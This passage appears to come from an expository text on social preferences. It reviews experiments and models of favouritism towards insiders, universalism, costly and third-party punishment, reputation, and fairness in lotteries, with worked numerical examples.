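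People gave more to compatriots than to others in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. It averaged 0.22 standard deviations and ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela. A meta-analysis of 212 earlier experiments found a somewhat larger difference, 0.32, for groups of all kinds. As in Hokkaido, people seemed to favour insiders rather than penalise outsiders, although the game gave them no way to take money from anyone.

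For half of the decisions, participants knew that the researchers would publish their choices online under a nickname. They gave more in public but favoured compatriots equally in public and in private, so a wish for a good reputation at home probably doesn't explain the favouritism. Yamagishi's test instead changed what the partner knew. Participants expected more from compatriots, and these expectations were correlated with favouritism, but in the statistical analysis they seem to account for only a small part of it.

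Romano and colleagues tested whether features of nations such as the rule of law, religion, kinship and disease explained the differences in favouritism, and none did. But in the same data, countries differed more in how much people gave to partners in general. People gave more in countries where it is easy to form new relationships, where values are more egalitarian and where infectious disease was historically rare. Outsiders may therefore do better in one country than in another for reasons unrelated to favouritism. Someone with a weight of 0.5 for insiders and 0.4 for outsiders shows some favouritism but will still pay 1 to give an outsider 3. Someone with a weight of 0.1 for both groups shows no favouritism but will not pay 1 to give 3 to a member of either group.

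### Measuring universalism

Ideally, we would measure the weights in a setting where partners make no decisions. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) did this in *Universalism* by surveying 63,788 people in 60 countries, mostly by telephone, in 2020 and 2021. Each respondent imagined dividing 1,000 dollars, or a comparable sum in local currency, between two people with the same standard of living, and could keep none of it. In two questions, the two people were a stranger from the respondent's country and an insider, who could be a relative, a friend, a neighbour or someone of the same religion or ethnic background. In a third, they were a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world.

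Cappelen and colleagues use a utility function with a separate weight for each person, in which each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. With a logarithmic function, the best division is

insider's share = insider's weight / (insider's weight + stranger's weight)

The first woman in the example, with weights of 0.5 for the insider and 0.2 for the outsider, would give 71 per cent to the insider. If each dollar always mattered equally, she would give the insider everything. In the survey, people gave everything to the insider in only 15 per cent of decisions and divided the money equally in 50 per cent.

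On average, respondents gave the insider about 63 per cent of the money, which implies that a stranger's weight is a little under 0.6 times an insider's. Strangers received about 26 per cent in China, India and Israel and 46 per cent in Ethiopia, so this ratio varied from roughly 0.35 to 0.85. About 27 per cent of respondents divided the money equally overall, and 6 per cent always gave the insider everything.

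The comparison between a compatriot and a foreigner is especially useful because both are strangers, so neither is likely to return the favour as a friend might. People still gave the compatriot over 60 per cent on average. Expected repayment can't easily explain this, so many people probably care more about compatriots than foreigners.

People may also favor insiders because they think they should. The researchers asked half of the respondents what would be morally right and the other half what they would do, and the average share for insiders differed by only 0.6 percentage points between the two groups. Telling some respondents to assume that both recipients were equally good people made no significant difference either. So the weights may partly represent a norm of looking after one's own, not just affection.

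The survey used imaginary money, and in 11 per cent of decisions people gave less to the insider, often apparently because they or the interviewer had reversed the answer. Cappelen and colleagues corrected about half of these, and most of their results were similar without the corrections. Respondents who gave strangers more were more likely to have helped a stranger in the previous month, but those who gave an equal share were only 6 percentage points more likely to have done so than those who gave nothing.

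Both global studies found much more variation within countries than between them. In the survey by Cappelen and colleagues, a person's country explained only 8.4 per cent of the variation in universalism. The studies still seem to disagree about nations, because Romano and colleagues found that favouritism hardly varied between them, while Cappelen and colleagues found large national differences. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the earlier study used a strategic game and online volunteers, so expectations about partners may have affected its results.

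Nor are rich countries unusually universalist, as some psychologists had supposed. The correlation between universalism and national income was slightly negative, at −0.24.

### Groups that fight and trade

Groups that distrust each other often trade, intermarry or form alliances. In the Kula exchange, which the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski described in 1922, men sail between islands off eastern Papua New Guinea to exchange shell valuables with lifelong partners, and barter ordinary goods on the same voyages. Montenegrin tribes had a "Court of Good Men" to settle blood feuds, and Andaman Islanders held peace dances. Chimpanzees, by contrast, cooperate within their communities but attack strangers whenever it is safe.

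Trade with outsiders is consistent with placing a negative weight on their payoffs. Someone with a weight of −0.2 will still accept a trade that gives each side 3, because it is worth 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 to her. But a fixed weight does not explain why the same two groups fight at one time and keep the peace at another.

Beliefs about how outsiders will respond can explain cooperation with them. Suppose that when one side raids another, the raiders gain 2 and the other side loses 4. If a woman puts a weight of −0.2 on the outsiders' payoffs, a raid by her side is worth 2.8 to her if nobody retaliates, and a raid in return is worth −4.4. She therefore raids only if doing so raises the probability of a counter-raid by less than 64 percentage points. If she thinks the outsiders will attack whatever she does, she raids. If a peace ceremony convinces her that they will attack only in response, she stays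 at home, even though she dislikes them as much as before. Someone with a weight of zero, who feels no hatred towards the outsiders, would still raid if it raised the probability by less than 50 percentage points.

Conduct can change the weights too. Hugh-Jones and Leroch (2011), in *Reciprocity towards Groups*, use the term "group reciprocity" for retaliation against someone who has done nothing wrong but belongs to the same group as the offender. A person who retaliates this way may have wished the whole group well a week earlier. A utility function that represents her must therefore let the weights depend on what members of the group have done, as well as on who they are.

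Institutions may also shape the weights over a lifetime. Cappelen and colleagues found that people who had lived longer under democracy were more universalist than expected for their age and country, and that migrants from more democratic countries were more universalist than other migrants in the same place. This evidence is tentative because the estimates for democracy were statistically significant only with the corrections to the survey answers. If the effect is real, a model with fixed group-dependent weights can describe whom people favour now but will wrongly predict how they treat outsiders after their institutions change.

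## Could self-interested people sustain the same norms?

A woman who stays home because a raid would provoke a counter-raid keeps the peace without caring about the people she would have attacked. Self-interested people might keep other norms for similar reasons, and even make sacrifices to enforce them, provided they expect to keep dealing with each other.

Suppose a villager shares a pasture with a neighbour who has begun to graze too many animals. Confronting him would cost her 1 unit now. He would then go back to his fair share, which is worth 0.5 to her in every later season. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a unit next season is worth to her now. It is below 1 because she is impatient and because one of them may move away. The later gains are worth

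0.5δ + 0.5δ² + 0.5δ³ + … = 0.5δ/(1 − δ)

which is at least 1 if δ is at least two thirds. If δ is 0.9, the gains are worth 4.5 and she confronts him. If δ is 0.5, they are worth only 0.5 and she puts up with the overgrazing. Her utility depends only on her own material payoff. In the earlier formula for punishment, q × D + R > c, her R is zero and D is simply the value of the seasons she protects.

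### Norms as equilibria

Punishers need not sacrifice anything if they punish by no longer cooperating with the offender. Guala's *Reciprocity* (2012) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while someone who defects on a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. Suppose they play repeatedly, and each cooperates until the other defects, then always defects. Cooperating throughout is worth 2/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth 3 now and 1 in every later round, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if δ is at least one half. The threat is credible because a player facing someone who always defects gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating.

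These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can do better by changing only her own strategy. There are many other equilibria. The folk theorem says that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on her. In Guala's example, one player cooperates on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays and the other on the remaining four days. Their average payoffs are about 1.71 and 1.29, which is unfair, but both prefer this to the 1 they would get if cooperation collapsed. So self-interest can explain why people keep to an established norm, but not why they have that norm rather than another. History and shared expectations have to explain that, which would fit the large differences between societies.

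Guala calls this kind of behaviour weak reciprocity. Strong reciprocity means rewarding or punishing people even at a net cost to oneself. Weak reciprocity works best when the players are patient, the group is small and everyone knows what everyone else has done. In a large group, a member who stops cooperating to punish an offender also hurts innocent members. The group then needs a punishment that affects only the offender, and somebody has to bear its cost.

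### Who punishes those who fail to punish?

Suppose ten villagers share the pasture, and stopping the offender is worth only 0.05 per season to each of them. With a δ of 0.9, the future benefit is 0.45 each and 4.5 in total. Confronting him still costs 1, so no self-interested villager will do it alone, although the group would gain. Even if each villager stood to gain more than 1, she would prefer that someone else confront him. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

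One solution is to punish those who fail to punish. A villager loses 0.55 overall by confronting the offender, so she will do it if the others would take more than 0.55 from her for failing to. But the others also need a reason to punish her. In a game without a known end, a single rule can provide that reason if failing to punish a rule-breaker counts as breaking the rule. But such a rule can enforce almost anything. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise practices that benefit nobody, and Guala imagines a gang of moralists who keep a community from adopting a better practice because it departs from what they consider correct.

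The villagers could also act together. If all ten share the cost, each loses 0.1 and gains 0.45. In a 2010 model by Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, people first signal that they are willing to punish, and they go ahead only if enough others have signalled, so no one has to face the offender alone. A villager may still be tempted to stay out, but the cost she avoids is much smaller.

### Bystanders who punish each other

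*Collective Sanction Enforcement* (Kamei, Sharma and Walker, 2025) tested higher-order punishment with 516 students in Newcastle, Britain, and Sonipat, India. Two players started with 40 points each, and each could send 16 to the other, which the experimenters tripled. Each player had 72 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. A player who defected on a cooperator had 88 and left the other with 24. One bystander in the first version, and three in the second, had 60 points each and could spend up to 10 on punishing each player, at the usual three-for-one rate. In a third version, the three bystanders could then punish one another. Everyone played only once, so self-interested bystanders should never have punished anybody.

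In Britain, 83 per cent of lone bystanders punished a player who had defected on a cooperator. When there were three bystanders, each punished less, as one would expect if they were leaving it to the others. This drop largely disappeared when the bystanders could punish each other. The table shows the average amount that a player with a cooperative partner had left after punishment.

| | One bystander | Three bystanders | Three who could punish each other |
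|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, player cooperates | 70.4 | 68.0 | 64.4 |
| Britain, player defects | 76.3 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| India, player cooperates | 72.0 | 66.9 | 63.9 |
| India, player defects | 84.2 | 67.7 | 71.5 |

In the last British version, players no longer earned more by defecting on a cooperator, but they did earn more by defecting on a defector. A self-interested player would therefore have done best to do what she expected her partner to do. In India, bystanders punished defectors less and cooperators relatively more, and defecting remained more profitable. Even in Britain, the better incentives did not produce more cooperation. The rates were 67, 81 and 63 per cent in the three versions, and the differences were not statistically significant. The players decided only once, so they had no chance to learn what bystanders would do.

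The bystanders' treatment of each other is also informative about their preferences. When a British bystander had punished such a defector less than another bystander had, the stricter one punished her in 55 per cent of cases. Inequality aversion could explain this, because someone who spends less on punishment has more money left. But it would also predict that bystanders who had paid to harm one of two cooperators would punish those who had left the cooperators alone. In fact, people who harmed cooperators were the more likely targets. The experiment's first write-up, Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2023), in *Sanction Enforcement among Third Parties*, described the punishment of lenient bystanders as consistent with social preferences such as inequality aversion. The 2025 version favours a wish to conform, with the utility function

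U = −p − φ × f(p − average p)

where p is what a bystander spends on punishment, φ is her sensitivity to the norm and f is the cost of departing from it. If f is the square of the difference, her best choice is the average minus 1/(2φ), so she always wants to punish a little less than the others. If everyone had this function and judged the average correctly, punishment would unravel to nothing. The function can therefore explain the results only if bystanders overestimated each other's punishment, or if the "average" stands for what they thought people ought to do. The players in the dilemma did expect more punishment than they got, but Kamei and colleagues did not ask the bystanders what they expected.

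### Punishment as a signal

Someone who punishes may also gain a reputation for being trustworthy. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) describes a model in which some people benefit from cooperating when others trust them, and some benefit from exploiting that trust. Nobody can see which type a stranger is, but trustworthy people tend to lose less by punishing a wrongdoer. The victims and leaders who reward them for cooperating may also reward them for protecting others, and trustworthy people have more partners to shield them from retaliation.

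Suppose half of all people are trustworthy, and that choosing a trustworthy partner gains you 1 while choosing an exploitative one loses you 2. Choosing at random then loses 0.5 on average. Suppose also that 40 per cent of trustworthy people, but only 10 per cent of exploitative ones, would lose little by punishing, and that only these people punish. Four out of five punishers are then trustworthy, so choosing a punisher gains 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on average. Only two in five non-punishers are trustworthy, so choosing one loses 0.8 on average. People should therefore choose only punishers, and anyone who would lose less by punishing than they would gain from a partnership should punish.

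Jordan and colleagues tested this online. A participant first had the chance to punish someone who had refused to share money. Another participant then decided how much money to entrust to the first, knowing whether she had punished. The experimenters tripled the money, and she could return as much as she liked. People took punishment as a sign of trustworthiness, entrusting punishers with 16 percentage points more of their money than non-punishers. Punishers were in fact more trustworthy, returning 8 percentage points more of what they received.

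When participants could also share money themselves, which is a clearer sign of trustworthiness, 30 per cent of them punished instead of 41 per cent. Punishers then received only 4 percentage points more than non-punishers and were no more trustworthy. In another experiment, the second stage was an ultimatum game, in which a reputation for retaliating would be useful. Punishers gained only 3 percentage points there, which suggests that people saw punishers more as trustworthy than as dangerous.

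The drop from 41 to 30 per cent is good evidence that reputation affects punishment. But all the potential punishers knew that someone would see what they had done, so the experiment does not show how many would have punished unobserved. Jordan and colleagues do not think punishers need to calculate the benefit to their reputation. They may act from moral outrage, which benefits them on average in daily life, and may continue to punish out of habit in anonymous situations where they gain nothing from it. In that case people would still have a taste for punishment, and self-interest would explain why they have it.

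### How a costly taste could evolve

A taste for punishment could also spread through competition between groups. Groups with many punishers cooperate more, so they may prosper and replace other groups. Selection within groups works against punishers, because they earn less than people who cooperate and leave the punishing to others. Many biologists doubt that selection between groups is strong enough to outweigh this, but Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson argued in 2003 that for punishment it does not need to be very strong. Cooperating lowers a person's payoff by the same amount however many others do it, whereas punishing lowers it only slightly once offenders are rare. If punishing an offence lowers a punisher's payoff by 1 and she has to do so once in fifty seasons, she falls behind by only 0.02 a season on average. A small advantage for her group can make up for that. The argument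 requires groups to remain distinct, and Guala notes that too many immigrants with different habits would undermine it.

Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer proposed an explanation in the late 1980s that does not depend on competition between groups. Suppose a thief can take animals worth 5 from a herder, who can then pay 3 to inflict a loss of 10 on him without getting anything back. A selfish herder, who cares only about her material payoff, won't retaliate, and thieves who know this will rob her. A vengeful herder will retaliate, so thieves who know she is vengeful leave her alone. Those who don't know rob her anyway, and she loses 8 instead of 5. Although each act of revenge makes her poorer, she loses less on average than the selfish herder if more than three in eight thieves know she is vengeful.

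The taste for revenge has to be visible for this to work, and a herder who only seemed vengeful would do even better. Frank therefore emphasised emotions such as anger, which people find hard to fake. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari turned the idea into an evolutionary model. People in the model choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, but preferences spread according to the material payoffs they bring. A preference that sometimes makes people act against their material interests can spread if others recognise it and adjust their behaviour.

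### Acts and dispositions

After a robbery, the herder maximises her material payoff by doing nothing. But if she could choose her character before any thief came along, a vengeful one might be the best choice, because her character also affects what other people do. When a vengeful herder takes revenge, she maximises a utility function in which the thief's loss is worth more than 3 to her, and having that function may leave her materially better off.

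Philosophers disagree about whether this makes the revenge itself rational for someone who cares only about her own payoff. David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, it is rational to carry out that policy. Derek Parfit replied that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. The dispute matters little for representing the herder's behaviour, since she has the disposition either way.

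Pat Barclay makes a related point in a reply printed with Guala's article. A man may punish because he is angry, and people may treat him better afterwards, but that does not mean he punished to get better treatment. The evolutionary benefit explains why he gets angry, and a utility function fitted to his choices will reflect the anger.

### How common is costly punishment in the field?

Guala accepts that experiments measure real motives, but he doubts that people outside the laboratory keep up cooperation by each punishing offenders at a personal loss. When he checked the anthropological studies cited for this claim, he found that they did not support it. Hunter-gatherers mostly use gossip, ridicule and exclusion, which do little harm to the punishers. Hadza foragers in East Africa told one anthropologist that they simply move away from people who are lazy or stingy. Polly Wiessner recorded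 171 episodes of punishment among the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana. About 8 per cent had bad consequences for the punishers, counting damaged friendships, and only 2 per cent led to fights. None of the cases that went badly concerned sharing or laziness.

When people do impose material penalties, they usually act together. The Mbuti of central Congo hunt by driving animals into a line of nets. A man named Cephu once secretly placed his net in front of everyone else's. The group mocked him, suggested that he leave, and took all his meat. He had too few supporters to fight back, and the group ate the meat, so they lost nothing by punishing him.

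Communities in the Italian region of Trentino went further and made punishment profitable. From about 1200 until Napoleon abolished the system, villages wrote charters for their common pastures and appointed guards, who kept a third of every fine. Guala thinks such institutions avoid the feuds that private punishment can cause. Most punishment experiments don't let offenders retaliate. In those that do, people avenge about a quarter of all punishments, and the gains in cooperation disappear.

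Guala's critics dispute both his definition and his evidence. Bowles, Boyd, Sarah Mathew and Richerson argue that punishment is costly whenever the punisher loses more than she gains, however small the loss, and that punishing together is compatible with strong reciprocity. The Turkana are East African herders with no central government. When a Turkana man shows cowardice in a raid, others of his age group beat him, though they are not the people he let down. Among the Aranda of central Australia, elders sent young men to execute offenders, and in two recorded cases the offender's relatives killed the executioners.

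Simon Gächter replies that punishment should be rare where it works. In an experiment he ran with colleagues, groups of three played 50 rounds, and each member could contribute up to 20 tokens per round to a common fund. In the second half, members contributed 17.6 tokens on average if they could punish each other and 6.4 if they could not. Those who could punish used only 5 per cent of their opportunities in that half, compared with 14 per cent in the first. In the group with the median level of contributions, nobody punished anyone after round 18.

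Guala answers that rarity is hardly evidence for costly punishment, and that the Turkana study he saw did not measure the cost of punishing. He is right that rarity does not favour either side, because self-interested people who expected punishment would also behave well and so seldom be punished. The last round of Gächter's experiment is more helpful, because punishment rose even though it could no longer protect future earnings. At least some of the punishers were therefore not acting merely to secure later cooperation.

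Jordan and colleagues cite field evidence that Guala did not have. In 2012 Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis published an experiment in which actors broke everyday rules in front of passengers at the main underground station in Athens. A minority of passengers rebuked the actors, whom they were unlikely to meet again. In a later experiment with Bettina Rockenbach, strangers also punished offenders by refusing to help them, and were less likely to confront them when they had that option. Other strangers did not reward those who confronted an offender. This is evidence against reputation as the motive, at least among people passing through a station. But a rebuke takes little effort, and these studies do not show that such punishment makes a whole community follow its norms.

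### Selfish or social utilities?

We can often represent the same norm with either self-interested or other-regarding preferences. Suppose two villagers both confront a neighbour who overgrazes the pasture, at a cost of 1 each. One has a discount factor δ of 0.9 and cares only about her own payoff, so confronting him is worth 4.5 to her. The other has a δ of 0.5 but also values his discomfort at 1.2, so confronting him is worth 1.7 to her. They treat the neighbour the same way, but only the second would confront a traveller whom neither will see again.

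This is why one-shot anonymous experiments are the main test between the two representations. The bystanders in Zurich, Newcastle and Sonipat had no future dealings to protect, and in other experiments people punished even in secret. A selfish utility function does not fit these choices if the punishers understood their situation.

Some critics reply that subjects did not understand that the game was one-shot, and behaved as if it would continue. Guala, though sceptical about costly punishment in the field, rejects this defence. He points out that people behave differently in one-shot and repeated games, and that they go on punishing after dozens of rounds. Even if they punish out of a habit learned elsewhere, representing their choices in the experiment still requires a utility function with a positive R.

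But a positive R in the laboratory does not show how much R contributes to a norm in a village, where people also have selfish reasons to punish. We could learn more by observing what happens when those reasons weaken. In Trentino, large and accessible villages, where it was harder to keep watch over the pastures, were more likely to adopt charters than small and remote ones. Their inhabitants evidently thought that any taste they had for punishing offenders was not enough to protect the pastures.

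## What if fairness depends on chances?

People who punish sometimes have to choose between offenders. Suppose Marco and Piero have each grazed ten animals too many on the village pasture, and the only penalty available is a winter of guard duty in a mountain hut with room for one. The villager who must decide doesn't mind which of them goes, but she would much rather toss a coin than pick one, because she thinks two equally guilty men should run an equal risk.

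Many people would agree with her. Yet no utility function over the outcomes "Marco goes" and "Piero goes" fits her preferences, and it takes only two lines to show why:

1. She is indifferent between sending Marco and sending Piero. By independence, she must stay indifferent if we mix each option equally with sending Piero, so a toss between Marco and Piero is exactly as good as a "toss" between Piero and Piero.
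2. A toss between Piero and Piero sends Piero for certain, so the real toss is no better than simply sending Piero.

If both outcomes have utility u, the toss has an expected utility of ½u + ½u = u. If she slightly preferred to send Marco, the toss's expected utility would fall between those of the two options, so she should send Marco.

The villager cares about ex ante fairness, which is equality of people's chances before the coin lands. She can't achieve ex post fairness, which is equality of what they have afterwards, because one man will spend the winter in the hut and the other at home.

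### Diamond's policy and Machina's mother

The economist Peter Diamond published an example of this kind in 1967 as an objection to John Harsanyi's argument for adding up people's utilities. One policy gives person A a utility of 1 and person B a utility of 0. The other gives each an even chance of being the one who gets 1. A society that values both people equally and obeys independence must be indifferent between these policies, but Diamond preferred the lottery because it gives B a fair chance. He accepted independence for a person's own gambles but thought society may also care about how it reaches an outcome.

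In Mark Machina's 1989 version, which *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) retells, a mother has one treat and two children. She would like to split the treat but can't, and she strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. Governments have made similar choices, for example by using lotteries to decide whom to draft.

### Two ways to value a lottery

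The utility functions that economists use to explain generosity and punishment mostly assign numbers to divisions of money that involve no chance. Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, examine two obvious ways to extend these functions to lotteries. One is to calculate the utility of each possible division and average those utilities, as expected utility theory requires. The other is to calculate each person's average payoff and apply the utility function to those averages.

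*Social Preferences under Risk* (Saito 2013) illustrates the difference with a man who finds a single Super Bowl ticket. He can go secretly, or tell his brother and toss a coin for it. Suppose the ticket is worth 1 to either brother, and the man has a Fehr–Schmidt function with a = 1 for his dislike of being behind and b = 0.6 for his dislike of being ahead. Going secretly is then worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 to him, and staying at home while his brother goes is worth −1.

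| Option | Average of the utilities | Utility of the average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Go secretly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Toss for one ticket | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Toss for two tickets, so that both go or neither does | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If he averages the utilities, he has no reason to toss for the ticket, because he will dislike the inequality whoever wins. Fudenberg and Levine prove that preferences satisfying independence rule out ex ante fairness, even in a very weak sense. This weak sense requires only that there is some sacrifice a person would not make if the outcome were certain, but would make on one side of a coin toss if the other side were bad enough for the other person. For example, she may like 8 for herself and 5 for the other person at least as much as 7 each. Now suppose she chooses between these splits for heads, while tails gives her 1,000 and him nothing. She might then prefer 7 each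 on heads, because he already runs the risk of tails. Independence forbids this, since tails is the same in both gambles.

The result applies to the models of Fehr and Schmidt, Bolton and Ockenfels, Charness and Rabin, and others, if their utilities are averaged in this way. The proof uses only fair coin flips. Fudenberg and Levine point out that the result therefore also applies to versions of prospect theory, the best-known alternative to expected utility theory, that don't distort even chances.

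Applying the function to average payoffs gives the toss a value of 0.5, as if each brother had half a ticket. This allows for ex ante fairness but violates independence, because the toss is better than both of its possible results. It also ignores ex post fairness. A toss that gives both brothers a ticket or neither has the same average payoffs as a toss for one ticket, so the man would be indifferent between them.

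Fudenberg and Levine show that this second problem is also a general one. Suppose the man prefers shared fates, so if his brother wins on heads, he would rather win on heads than on tails. Suppose also that his attitude to gambles over his own payoff doesn't depend on what his brother gets. Then he must also prefer to win on heads when his brother wins on tails. But that is a preference for opposite fates, which contradicts the first preference as long as he doesn't care about heads or tails in themselves. So if a person values shared fates, his attitude to his own risks must depend on other people's payoffs.

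### Combining the two kinds of fairness

Fudenberg and Levine suggest averaging the two methods, and Saito worked out which axioms lead to this formula:

V = λ × (utility of the average payoffs) + (1 − λ) × (average of the utilities)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on ex ante fairness. Saito keeps the independence axiom only for mixtures with an option that gives everyone the same payoff. Saito also assumes that one lottery is at least as good as another overall if it is at least as good in both equality of chances and equality of results.

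For a toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the first number is the man's payoff, the average payoffs are ½ each. The utilities of the two results are 1 − b and −a. The value of the toss is therefore

V = λ × ½ + (1 − λ) × ½(1 − b − a) = ½[1 − (1 − λ)(a + b)]

Going secretly is worth 1 − b, so he tosses the coin if λ is above (1 + a − b)/(a + b). With a = 1 and b = 0.6, that threshold is 0.875. If his λ is 0.9, the toss is worth 0.42 and going secretly is worth 0.4. The toss for two tickets is still worth 0.5, so he cares about both kinds of fairness.

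The threshold rises to about 0.96 for someone with a = 4, and nobody with b below 0.5 tosses. Dictators with b above 0.5 share money equally, so the people who toss should be among those who would have split the prize if they could. In Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution, 40 per cent of people have b above 0.5.

The Fehr–Schmidt function ignores inequality between other people, so the villager's case needs another term. Without it, if she is at least as well off as both men, one full penalty for Marco bothers her as much as half a penalty each, and the toss gains her nothing. Suppose the new term lowers her utility by c for each unit of inequality between the two men, and the penalty is worth one unit. Sending either man then lowers her utility by c through this term. A toss gives the men equal average payoffs, so it lowers her utility by only (1 − λ)c, and she strictly prefers it if λ is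 above zero.

Saito's model also weakens one piece of evidence against inequality aversion. About half of Charness and Rabin's participants took 375 instead of 400 so that the other person would get 750, but they chose before they knew who would be the dictator. Saito's earlier *Social Preferences under Uncertainty* (2012) points out that an unequal division can then still give both people equal chances. Suppose a woman with a = 1 and b = 0.6 expects the other person to choose the unequal division too. If she does the same, each of them has an even chance of 375 or 750. The formula implies that she does so if λ is above two thirds, although she would never choose 375 against 750 if she knew she was the dictator.

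### Do people give away chances?

Saito cites an experiment by Philipp Kircher, Sandra Ludwig and Alvaro Sandroni in which 60 people could keep a euro, give it to the Red Cross or choose a 50-50 lottery between the two. A quarter chose the lottery.

Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, compared giving money with giving chances. Each of 76 dictators at the University of Maryland had 100 tokens, worth 10 dollars, and could give any number to a recipient. In one version the tokens were money. In others, the tokens a dictator gave away were chances of a prize for the recipient, and in some of these the tokens she kept were also chances.

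| What the tokens were | Average given | Gave something | Gave exactly half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for both | 21.1 | 50% | 22% |
| Money for the dictator, chances of 100 for the recipient | 15.6 | 51% | 12% |
| Money for the dictator, chances of 50 for the recipient | 15.4 | 61% | 12% |
| Chances of a single prize of 100 | 18.2 | 43% | 16% |
| Chances of 100 in two separate lotteries | 16.3 | 46% | 16% |

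When only one person could win, 33 of the 76 dictators gave away some of their chances. A dictator who cares only about final payoffs should give nothing, because every token she gives makes it more likely that the other person gets everything and she gets nothing, and all the standard models imply that she prefers the reverse.

A dictator who cares only about average payoffs should give the same number of tokens in every version, because each token always lowers her own average payoff by one and raises the recipient's by one. But dictators gave less when they kept money and the recipient got only a chance. Brock and colleagues conclude that people care about both chances and results. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016), in a comment on *Dictating the Risk*, accept the evidence on chances but consider the evidence on results weak. They object that the most relevant versions did not differ significantly,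 that dictators may have disliked risk, and that the versions differed in how much was disclosed.

As Saito's model predicts, dictators who gave more money also tended to give more chances. But the model predicts that people will give away either exactly half of their chances or none. Of the 33 who gave away some of their chances of winning the single prize, only 12 gave half, while 15 gave less and 6 gave more.

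In *Probabilistic social preference* (2018), Bin Miao and Songfa Zhong had dictators choose the probabilities of two divisions of money. The choices of 86 out of 157 people fitted pure selfishness, but a substantial number of people randomised at least once. Some did so even when one of the divisions gave nothing to either person. Suppose the first division gives 4 dollars to the dictator and 16 to the other person, and the second gives both nothing. Both parts of Saito's formula then change in proportion to the probability of the first division, so a dictator with such preferences should choose it for certain if she likes it better than nothing, and otherwise reject it for certain. The formula therefore can't explain why anyone would randomise. Miao and Zhong propose that the dislike of inequality instead grows with the square of the gap. Halving the probability of the first division then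 halves both people's average payoffs but cuts the dislike of the gap between those averages to a quarter, so a mixture can be the best choice.

### Do people really want the lottery?

People may also randomise because they can't make up their minds. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that a sizeable share randomise even when one option is plainly better than the other. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) let 900 people mix pairs of lotteries over their own money, then asked them to choose between each mixture and one of the original lotteries. Someone who wanted the mixture should have chosen it again. Fewer than 15 per cent of cases fitted this pattern, while about 75 per cent fitted noisy choice, in which a person leans towards one option but wavers.

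None of these lotteries involved fairness, so the percentages may not apply to the mother or the villager. Still, to show that people prefer fair chances, an experimenter needs to make them give something up for fairness.

Andreoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 20 lottery tickets and two poor families in Kenya. A computer divided ten of the tickets between the families, and each participant divided the other ten. The family whose ticket was drawn received a donation of 10 dollars. The participants, students in San Diego, had no stake in the result and no reason to favour either family. If the computer had given eight tickets to family A and two to family B, most participants gave two to A and eight to B, so that each family had ten.

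The experimenters then offered 72 of the participants a larger donation if they moved all of their own tickets to the family they had given fewer. Anyone who valued the families equally and maximised expected utility should have agreed, because the winner would get more and it would not matter who won. But participants refused an extra 10 cents in 75 per cent of cases and an extra 5 dollars in 47 per cent. Those who refused the 5 dollars were willing to make the donation a third smaller than it could have been to keep the chances as they were, so they weren't just indifferent or undecided.

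### Why not toss again?

A preference for fair chances raises a problem once the lottery is over. In Machina's story, the mother tosses the coin and Abby wins. Her brother Ben then points out that their mother prefers a toss to giving Abby the treat, so she should toss again. If she agrees and Abby wins again, Ben can keep repeating the argument until he wins.

The economist Peter Hammond argued in the 1980s that such cases count against anyone who violates independence. He relied on two principles. The first is that a person should carry out a plan she can still complete if she thought it best when she made it. The second is that she should consider only what can still happen. Together with the usual background assumptions, these principles imply expected utility maximisation. If the mother ignores the past, she is in the same position after the toss as before it, so she would prefer to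 toss again and would abandon her plan.

Machina rejected the demand to ignore the past. The mother may take into account that Ben has already run a risk, and she answers him that he has had his chance. She also has a good reason to stop, because if she tosses again whenever Abby wins, Abby's chance of the treat is only ½ × ½ = ¼. A second toss would therefore be unfair by the same standard that led her to toss the first time.

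To predict what Machina's mother will do, we need to know both her present options and how she arrived at them. This isn't hard in a family, where everyone remembers the coin toss. But the expected-utility axioms require a single ranking of lotteries over who gets the treat, and her preferences no longer form one.

### People who change their minds after the draw

Andreoni and colleagues also tested whether people behave like Machina's mother. After participants had divided their tickets, the experimenters drew the winning ticket and told them whether it was one of theirs or one of the computer's. If it was one of theirs, the experimenters unexpectedly let them divide their ten tickets again before learning which one had won.

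In 44 per cent of the 478 cases, participants first equalised the families' overall chances and then switched to giving each family five of their own tickets. They equalised the overall chances and then left the tickets alone, as Machina's mother would have done, in only 17 per cent of cases. Experience with both kinds of decision did not make switching less common.

Suppose the computer gave all its tickets to family A, and a participant gave all hers to family B. If one of her tickets wins, B gets the money. If she then divides her tickets equally, she in effect gives A a second chance to win. A wins half the time with the computer's tickets and another quarter with hers, so its overall chance is 75 per cent.

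If these participants were inconsistent and regretted it, they should have wanted to stop themselves from switching. In another version, 72 people first had some experience of revising their choices, and then could give up the right to revise. They gave it up in 41 per cent of cases, insisted on keeping it in 30 per cent and said they didn't care in the rest. But the people who had always switched from equal overall chances to an equal division of their own tickets wanted to keep the right more than half the time, and gave it up only 17 per cent of the time. Those who had never revised anything were the keenest to give it up, perhaps to avoid having to confirm their choices again.

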